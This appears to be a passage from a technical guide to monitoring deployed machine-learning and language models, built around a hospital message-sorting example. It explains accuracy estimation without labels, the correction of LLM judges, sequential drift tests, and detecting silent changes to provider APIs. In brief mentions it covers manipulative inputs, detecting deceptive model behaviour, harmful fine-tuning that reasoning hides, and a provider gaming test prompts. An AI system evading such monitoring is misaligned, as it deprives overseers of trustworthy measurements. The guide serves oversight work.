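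In a 12-week example with the subscription model, where labels took 37 days to arrive, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and nothing the method reproduced explained the drop. The method was more useful for choosing what to fix. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many subscribers, but fixing it would have helped little, while correcting a changed payment code would have helped most.

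### Reading accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model were perfectly calibrated on new data, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and adjusting their confidence on old data does not guarantee calibration on new data. A simple correction assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If the hospital's model is 92.5% accurate on old messages, and its average confidence falls from 97% on those to 94% on new ones, its estimated accuracy on the new messages is 89.5%.

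Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence cases instead:

1. On old labelled cases, find the threshold *t* for which the share of cases with confidence below *t* equals the error rate.
2. On new cases, use the share below *t* as the estimated error rate.

The hospital's model is wrong on 7.5% of its old messages, so ATC sets the threshold at the confidence that 7.5% of those messages fall below, for example 0.62. If 14% of a new clinic's messages fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 86%. ATC assumes that the number of messages below the same threshold still equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same messages.

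Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text data after calibrating each model on old data. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. It includes an estimate from the disagreement between two models, which the next part explains.

| New data | Average confidence | Change in confidence | Reweighting by confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
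|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs from other sources | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within the same categories | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but an error of 11 points is too large for most decisions. A hospital that adds a children's clinic will also see new kinds of case. Garg and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical model that ATC also overestimates accuracy when the inputs cover a narrower range than before. If the wound nurse starts work, accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.

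Later benchmarks have not found a single method that works best in every case. *ALSA* (2025) compares methods on four variants of standard image collections. ATC had the smallest error on one, another existing method on one, and versions of the paper's own method on the other two. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares 12 measures by how close their relationship to accuracy is to a straight line across many test sets. A measure can do well on that test and still need labels from shifted data to convert it into an accuracy percentage, and the conversion may not work for a different shift. When Garg and colleagues fitted one on familiar kinds of living things, its estimates were still off by 13 points on new kinds.

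An estimate of overall accuracy can also miss a drop on rare but important cases. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each answer separately and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining objects in images. They mainly studied changes in how images are taken, such as the use of a different scanner, so the gains may not apply when the patients or the right answers change.

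### Reading accuracy from disagreement

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same type of neural network twice on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The share of new images on which the two networks disagreed was close to each network's error rate:

estimated error = share of new cases on which the two models give different answers

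Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the collection of all possible runs is well calibrated. This is surprising because two models with the same error rate could make identical mistakes and never disagree. Suppose 80% of runs send a certain kind of message to urgent care and 20% send it to appointments. Calibration means that urgent care is right for 80% of those messages and appointments for 20%. A random run is then wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and two random runs also disagree 32% of the time.

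The equality held under some changes of image style but failed under others, such as when networks trained on photographs classified sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, so the estimate can be least reliable when an operator most needs it. Checking the calibration requires labels.

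*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses many models and includes a partial check. As the section on scope explained, accuracy on new data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on old data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which can be measured without labels, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data. For a newly collected version of ImageNet, the agreement line gives an estimate of about 71% for a model with 80% accuracy on the old data, while the line through the true accuracies gives 69%.

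On the tissue images from several hospitals, where old accuracy was a weaker guide, agreement did not follow a line closely either. An operator who saw that scatter would have had reason not to trust the estimate. But the link between the two lines is an observed pattern, so the impossibility argument still applies. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the agreement line does not move.

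Comparing language models' answers can also miss errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10% of messages and nine tenths of those errors are identical, they disagree on only 2% of messages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

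Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer a way to estimate accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions. In one set of science results, a model's repeated answers largely agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

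shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models share 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that a pair both accepted were false.

One way to prove some shared errors without labels is to test models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

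### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A small number of new labels removes the need for most of these assumptions. Suppose a second language model checks 10,000 of the hospital's sorting decisions and marks 84% as right. Staff check another 400, chosen at random from the same traffic, and find 89% right, while the model marks 83% of them as right. The model's figure was six points too low on these 400, so the hospital adds six points to 84% and estimates its accuracy at 90%.

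This is prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. With *f* for the judge's mark and *Y* for the human label, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the estimator is

accuracy = mean of *f* on unlabelled cases − mean of (*f* − *Y*) on labelled cases

The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Its standard error is √(var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + var(*f*)/*N*), for *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled cases. The gain in precision depends on how good the judge is, because it comes from replacing the variation in *Y* with the variation in the judge's mistakes, *f* − *Y*.

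The hospital's judge is not good enough. It passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is 90%, the 400 human labels alone have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while prediction-powered inference has 1.7. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's marks a weight λ:

accuracy = mean of *Y* on labelled cases + λ × (mean of *f* on unlabelled cases − mean of *f* on labelled cases)

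A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.39, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points, as if staff had checked 520 messages instead of 400. With a judge that passed 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, even the original method would lower the standard error to 0.8 points, as if staff had checked more than 1,300 messages.

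### When the judge's error rates change

The hospital may have no new labels, but know the judge's error rates from an earlier study. It can then correct the pass rate directly. The judge passes right answers at one rate and wrong answers at another, so

pass rate = accuracy × 90% + (1 − accuracy) × 30%

Solving for accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

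If the judge passes 84% of the new decisions, accuracy is (0.84 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 90%. But if it passes 50% of wrong answers in the new use instead of 30%, the same pass rate means accuracy is (0.84 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 85%. A hospital that kept the old rates would overestimate accuracy by five percentage points and see nothing unusual in the judge's marks. This could easily happen at the wound nurse's clinic, where a judge that hasn't been told about the nurse would pass most wound messages sent to urgent care.

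Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer this estimator because it allows for changes in accuracy. Suppose accuracy at a new clinic is 70% and the judge's error rates are unchanged. The judge passes 72%, and the formula corrects this to 70%. Adding the old six-point correction would give 78%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. With the hospital's 400 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimator has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the labels alone. Tuned prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when fresh labels from the new clinic are available. The Rogan-Gladen estimator makes more sense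 when the only labels are old and there is good reason to think that the judge's error rates have not changed.

An AI judge's error rates can differ greatly even between two models answering the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks placed it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, applied with the same error rates for both models, placed it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

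The warning sign was the difference between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates, which is the denominator of the formula. This difference was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference and its uncertainty for each model, and drawing weaker conclusions when it is small or varies between models.

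Measuring the judge's false-pass rate takes many labels because wrong answers are scarce. At 90% accuracy, 400 checked messages include only about 40 errors. If the judge passes 12 of them, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 16% to 44%. With a pass rate of 84%, the estimated accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 92%, even if the hospital knew the other two rates exactly.

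## Monitoring a model over months and years

An estimate of accuracy applies to the period its data came from. To follow a model for longer, the hospital has to repeat the measurement and decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. A fault can last for months if the hospital measures too rarely, but running an ordinary statistical test every day will produce many false alarms.

### What to record, how often and by whom

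*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It uses "gap" for a neglected topic and "barrier" for a known obstacle. The table combines some of the difficulties it describes with a possible plan for the hospital.

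| Category | What the hospital could record | How often and by whom | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of a random sample of messages that went to the right desk | Nurses label a sample every day | Barriers: detecting drift, missing high-quality labels |
| Operational | Latency, failures and length of the queue | Software records them continuously for the engineers | Barrier: logs scattered across many machines |
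| Human factors | How often staff overrule the model, and complaints | Desk managers review them every week | Gap: little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Messages written to manipulate the sorting | Security staff investigate each alert | Barrier: detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Access to patient data, and uses outside the agreed scope | A compliance officer checks every quarter and when rules change | Barrier: complex rules that keep changing |
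| Large-scale impacts | Delays to urgent care in different groups of patients | The medical director reviews them once a year | Gap: defining measures of benefit to people |

The plan is only an example, because Rao and colleagues list who should monitor and how often as open questions. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the hospital, the answer depends on how much effort each measurement takes. Recording latency takes almost none, so software can do it for every message, but each label takes a nurse's time. The hospital should also run some checks after specific events, such as a new clinic opening or a change to the web form, rather than on a fixed schedule.

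Workshop participants also found it unclear what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who investigates an alarm and who may switch the model off. Stored messages help engineers trace a mistake, but they contain medical details, so to protect privacy the hospital might delete the text after a few weeks and keep only the sorting decisions and labels.

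### How many labels it takes to see a fall

Suppose nurses label 100 randomly chosen messages a day, and the hospital wants to know if accuracy has fallen from 92.5% to 90%. It compares two periods at the 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of labels it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

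where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.069 + 0.09) / 0.025², or about 2,000 messages, which takes 20 days. A fall to 87.5% would take only about 560 messages in each period, but a fall to 91.5% would take about 11,500, or nearly four months of labelling.

These figures assume that both periods are the same size. If the hospital used its original test of only 1,000 messages as the first period, it would need about 8,800 new labels to detect the fall to 90%, because new labels don't reduce the uncertainty in the old figure. It would do better to label another 1,000 messages soon after deployment, while the system is still working normally.

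A problem at one clinic takes longer to detect. If a clinic sends 5% of the messages, a random sample includes about five of its messages a day, and collecting 2,000 labels from that clinic would take more than a year. The hospital can label a larger share of that clinic's messages, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

The hospital may not want to wait 20 days, so it might test each day's 100 labels against 92.5%. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in 30 days is

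1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The hospital could expect about 18 false alarms a year. The daily test is also bad at detecting real problems. A day's sample has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so after a fall to 90% the test would raise an alarm on only about one day in five.

Adding each day's labels to a growing total makes the tests more sensitive, but they are no longer independent. The chance of a false alarm within 30 days is about 28%, and it keeps rising as long as the hospital keeps testing. A Bonferroni correction for 30 daily tests would keep the total risk at 5%, but separate daily tests would then detect the fall to 90% on only about one day in 25. The hospital would also have to fix the number of tests in advance.

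### Tests designed for repeated checks

**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, adds up small signs of trouble until they become convincing. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The hospital expects 7.5 errors in 100 messages and wants to detect a rise to 10, so it can use the midpoint, 8.75, as its reference:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Each day, add the number of errors minus 8.75.
3. If the total is negative, set it back to zero.
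4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a chosen level, such as 15.

If a model makes 9, 12, 7 and 13 errors on four successive days, the total after each day is 0.25, 3.5, 1.75 and 6. By a standard approximation, this rule detects a fall to 90% after about 12 days on average and raises a false alarm once every two or three years. A lower alarm level would detect the fall sooner but raise more false alarms.

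The rule depends on the hospital knowing its normal error rate. If normal accuracy were really 91.5%, which is well within the uncertainty of the original test, the rule would trigger a false alarm about every two months.

**Adaptive windows** do not require a fixed reference. The best-known method, ADWIN (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), keeps a list of recent results, in this case whether each labelled message was sorted correctly. It splits the list in many ways into an older and a newer part. If accuracy in the two parts differs by more than chance is likely to explain, it discards the older part. The list therefore grows while accuracy is steady and shrinks after a change. Because ADWIN tries so many splits, it must require a larger gap than a single planned comparison would. It can also be slow to detect a gradual decline, because the older part of the list already includes some of it.

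**Anytime-valid tests** limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often somebody looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 7.5%. The hospital starts with £1. After each wrongly sorted message, it multiplies its money by 0.10/0.075, or 1.33, and after each correctly sorted one by 0.90/0.925, or 0.973. If the error rate really is 7.5%, the average multiplier is

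0.075 × 1.333 + 0.925 × 0.973 = 1

The bet is fair, so the hospital cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every message and raise an alarm at £20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. If the error rate is 10% from the start, the hospital reaches £20 after about 750 messages, or seven to eight days.

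This test gets slower at detecting a fall the longer the model works normally, because the money shrinks during that time. After 30 normal days, the hospital would typically have about a thousandth of a penny left and would need about 35 days to detect the same fall. CUSUM avoids this by setting its total back to zero, which is like topping the money up to £1 whenever it drops below that. But CUSUM has no lifetime limit on false alarms, so it will eventually raise a false alarm.

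### Monitoring with few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine an anytime-valid test with the prediction-powered estimator from the previous section. At each step, people label a few cases and a second model labels many more. The method then calculates two limits: a lower limit on the deployed model's average error rate since monitoring began, and an upper limit on its error rate under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when

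lower limit now > upper limit under normal conditions + tolerated increase

Zhang and colleagues proved that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, no matter how bad the second model is or how the data change. But the guarantee requires true labels for a random sample of the current traffic at every step.

In the main experiments, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the total false-alarm risk was 25%, which is high for a hospital. The table shows how many steps from the start it took for the true average error rate to pass the tolerated level and for each method to detect this.

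| Test | Limit passed | Labels only | Labels and a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with growing noise in the images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model, with harder questions from step 200 | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The second model shortened the delay by a fifth in the image test and by about an eighth in the language model test. More accurate second models shortened it more. When the method also adjusted how much it relied on the second model, the alarm in the language model test came at about step 509 with the weakest second model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the image test.

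The method is slow to detect late changes because it tracks the average since the start. If the hospital's error rate rose from 7.5% to 10% after a year, the average would be only 0.2 percentage points higher a month later. Zhang and colleagues intended the method for lasting declines, so an operator who needs to catch sudden faults should also run a faster test.

### How fast models age

How often to check a model depends partly on how quickly it gets worse. The best-known figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model type and data set. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments with random starting dates. They trained each model on one year of data, then divided its error on later data by its error at the time of training. They chose data without abrupt changes and models that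 predicted well at first.

Some models got gradually worse, and others worked well for a year or more before their errors rose sharply. In some cases, the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew. Two model types could also age very differently on the same data. For example, a neural network that predicted waiting times or weather might fail while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

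The 91% figure is weaker evidence about AI in general than it may seem. All the models predicted numbers, such as delays or temperatures, and none sorted cases into categories or wrote text. Of the 32 data sets, 15 covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices, so most of the evidence came from two industries. The paper also does not state how large an increase in error counted as degradation.

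A model with fixed weights always computes the same function, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs or the right answers change. Vela and colleagues argue that drift alone cannot explain ageing, because some models stayed accurate while their data drifted. Their results suggest instead that the size of a drift does not predict how much it harms a particular model.

An average can also hide large swings from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured these swings in models that predict loan defaults. If *A* is a year's AUROC and *C* is its calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual default rates, then

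volatility = average over years of |*A*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁| + |*C*ₜ − *C*ₜ₋₁|

One study of 1.35 million loans trained a first model on those issued before 2010, then compared four policies on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018.

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | 95% interval for volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.033 to 0.078 |
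| Adjust the predicted probabilities every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.036 to 0.118 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.028 to 0.066 |
| Update only after a large enough change | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.026 to 0.069 |

Yearly adjustment improved calibration on average but made it less steady, perhaps because each adjustment also fitted random variation in that year's data. The last policy had the lowest volatility, but this is weak evidence for it because the intervals overlap widely and the researchers chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it. The intervals are also doubtful. The researchers calculated them by drawing years at random, which puts distant years next to each other and breaks the sequence that volatility is supposed to measure. The estimate for the model without updates lies outside its own interval.

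Low volatility alone is not enough, since a model that is equally bad every year has zero volatility. The experiment also assumes that when the bank updates the model for the next year, it already knows which of the past year's loans defaulted, but a borrower may default much later.

Neither study gives a rate of ageing that the hospital could apply to its message sorter, but the hospital can estimate one by repeating the simulation on its own records. For example, it could train a copy of the model on messages from two years ago, test it on messages from each later month and see when accuracy began to fall. The result would reflect only past changes, so it would not predict the effect of a new illness or a new clinic.

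### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a model's output often changes the label, although monitoring usually assumes that the output has no effect on it. Suppose the hospital uses a second model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and staff phone everyone it flags. Of 1,000 patients flagged each month, 400 would miss their appointments without a call. The calls persuade half of those 400 to come, so only 200 patients miss their appointments. The share of correct warnings seems to have dropped from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before. Retraining on these records would make the model rate such patients as reliable, and staff would then stop calling the people who need a reminder.

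The way people act on a model's output can also make the model look better than it is. This may have happened with the sepsis alerts described earlier. In the message sorter, a clerk who sees the model's choice of desk may accept it without much thought. If clerks notice only 60% of the errors, the recorded error rate is 4.5% instead of 7.5%.

The message sorter's problem is easy to fix if nurses label the daily sample from the text alone, without seeing which desk the model chose. For missed appointments, no one can observe what a patient would have done without the call, so the hospital needs a comparison group. It could leave a random 5% of flagged patients without a call and use only their outcomes to check the model. With 50 such patients a month, the standard error would be about seven percentage points for a single month and two for a full year. Each month, about ten of these patients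 would miss an appointment that they would have kept if called.

A hospital could not ethically withhold care from patients with possible sepsis in this way. It can instead hide a new model's scores from doctors for a trial period, as Dutta and colleagues did. Once the model is in use, the hospital should at least record who saw each prediction and what they did next. Statisticians can use these records to adjust for what staff did, but only if the records also include why staff acted in some cases and not in others.

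Monitoring can become part of this loop. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked how intervening quickly would affect the measurement of drift. If engineers correct the model after every bad week, the long-term record will show steady accuracy, even if the model would have declined quickly without the corrections. The hospital therefore needs a dated log of every correction.

### When the provider changes the model

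In the examples so far, the weights stayed the same unless the hospital changed them. If the hospital rents a language model through an API, the provider can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the serving software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to this problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test gave the models 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told them to think step by step about whether each was prime.

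| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason and called almost every number composite (not prime). Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt left out that instruction, it scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the fall came from losing the benefit of reasoning.

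The reply *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) distinguishes a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows a model's main training, can change behaviour a lot and leave capability mostly intact. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes but used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The reply describes a further test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "composite". It concludes that both versions were equally bad at the task.

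That conclusion seems too strong, because in the later version of the paper half the numbers are composite and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. The reply excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, of which only about one in twenty is that hard to identify. The March version could probably recognize the easy ones, for example because they were even, and guessed "prime" for the rest. It was therefore more useful than the June version on ordinary numbers, even if neither could tell whether a hard one was prime.

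An operator can check whether a model still has a capability by rewording the prompt. If a new prompt restores the old score, only the behaviour has changed. But as the reply acknowledges, software built around the old prompt may stop working even if the capability remains. If the hospital's software expects only the name of a desk and the model starts adding a polite explanation, every message may fail until somebody rewrites the prompt or the software.

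Each week the hospital resends a fixed set of old messages with known answers, which lets it detect provider changes without new labels. Because the messages stay the same, a fall in accuracy must come from the model or the system around it. If accuracy falls on newly labelled messages but not on the fixed set, the patients or the hospital's own routing rules have probably changed.

Repeating the same messages also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, on the original 1,000 test messages, an update turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 25 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points. If the update made no difference on average, the 75 changes should split about evenly, and a split of 50 to 25 or worse would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The hospital can therefore use its 1,000 existing labels to detect a drop that would otherwise take 2,000 new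 labels in each of two periods. The hospital needs to update the answers whenever its routing rules change.

A test for changes in a language model needs a baseline, because the model may answer differently even when it hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its usual size shows how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

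Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A hospital that tests a model with full reasoning but runs it with less to save time could miss a similar change.

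### Detecting changes from outside

Providers sometimes announce problems. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice posted on 27 October, listed three affected parts of its API, but its first entry did not give a cause or describe how the answers had got worse. A provider may also take weeks to find a fault, as Anthropic's postmortems showed, so users have reason to run their own checks.

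Weekly tests on a thousand messages may be too expensive for someone who wants to watch hundreds of models every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use a much cheaper signal. They send the letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities the model gives to its most likely replies. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the method compares averages over many requests and tests the difference with random splits, as in the MMD test.

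In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers followed 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Most were in models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply, so none of the changes has been confirmed.

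Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. When such a prompt is repeated, rounding makes the model alternate between the two tokens, even at temperature zero. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time.

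The method works in three steps:

1. Send many short prompts three times each and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with that mix.

Three identical answers to one prompt prove little, since a prompt with two equally likely answers would give them a quarter of the time. The probability that five such prompts would all do so is only about 0.1%. The researchers also counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year.

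About three quarters of the 131 endpoints searched had suitable prompts. The method could not work on two others that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Providers that adopt batch-invariant code may also become harder to monitor this way, because the method depends partly on the variation that such code removes.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from a new chip or software version, or measure whether the answers have become better or worse. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. The hospital could run one of these cheap checks every hour and run its 1,000 old messages whenever the check detects a change. It should still run those messages on a regular schedule, because some changes, such as a limit on answer length, may leave the first token unchanged.

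## Restoring, extending or retiring a deployed model

Retraining the model on newer data, the obvious response to a monitoring alarm, can be the wrong repair. If a faulty web form has been cutting off messages after 100 characters, retraining would fit the model to shortened messages, and accuracy would fall again once somebody fixed the form. The alarm seldom identifies the cause. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a research review, notes that drift tests often give little information about why the data changed, and that poorly explained alerts wear out the people who answer them.

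### Finding the cause

Accuracy can fall because of a broken data feed, a server fault, a change to the product, or a real shift in the messages or their correct answers. The hospital should look for a real shift last, because it can check the other causes within hours and without new labels.

It can use its fixed set of old messages for this by sending them in at two points. Sending them straight to the model tests the model and the servers. Submitting them through the web form also tests everything that happens to a message before it reaches the model.

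| Old messages sent straight to the model | Old messages sent through the web form | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on one server | Worse for some messages | Server fault | Take that server out of use |
| Worse on every server | Worse | Change to the model, its instructions or its settings | Restore the previous version |
| As before | Worse | Broken data feed | Repair the feed |
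| As before | As before | Real shift | Label recent messages |

Testing with old messages cannot reveal a fault that affects only new inputs, such as a field added to the form last week. To find such a fault, engineers can compare the text a patient submitted with the text that reached the model. They also need a dated log of changes, because a fault in software shared by all the servers has the same effect as a change to the model.

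*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a similar search for larger systems. The engineer works backwards from the quantity that triggered the alarm. If a component's output has shifted but its input is stable, the fault is in that component. If the shift is already present where data enter the system, the cause is outside, and the engineer then asks whether the shift will last, since a brief outage elsewhere needs no retraining. Leest and colleagues point out that engineers can use records of where each value came from to locate a faulty component, but not to tell how much the fault harms the model, so the most conspicuous fault may not be the one to fix first.

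If the shift is real, the hospital needs to know whom it affects, since a large fall at one clinic may not show in the overall figure. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a test that first checks whether any subgroup has lost much accuracy, and then whether a change in a few variables explains the loss. An expert still has to confirm the cause, but the repair can then be limited to one clinic or one kind of message.

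### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | New labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A recent product change caused the fall | None | The old version may not work with newer software |
| Recalibration | The model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Hundreds or more | Frequent adjustments can follow chance variation |
| Reweighting | The mix of cases or answers has changed, but nothing else has | Few or none | The correction is wrong if the right answers changed |
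| Retraining | The link between inputs and answers has changed | Often thousands | The new version may break cases that used to work |
| Adaptation during use | Changes are frequent and labels arrive quickly | A steady supply | The model learns from wrong labels too |
| Handing uncertain cases to people | The model's confidence separates hard cases from easy ones | Some, to set the threshold | Reviewers may receive more than they can check |

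Rolling back to the earlier version is usually the fastest repair, if the hospital has kept the old weights, instructions and settings together. Rollback doesn't redirect messages that have already gone to the wrong desk, so the hospital should also re-sort every message received since the fault began and forward those whose desk changes.

**Recalibration** leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities. The simplest version adds one number, *b*, to every prediction on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

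new log-odds = old log-odds + *b*

If *b*, the constant added to the log-odds of each prediction, is −0.5, a prediction of 50% becomes 38% and one of 20% becomes 13%, but the patients' ranking stays the same. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends this kind of small correction when a model's ranking is intact, and re-estimating the model when the links between predictors and outcomes have changed.

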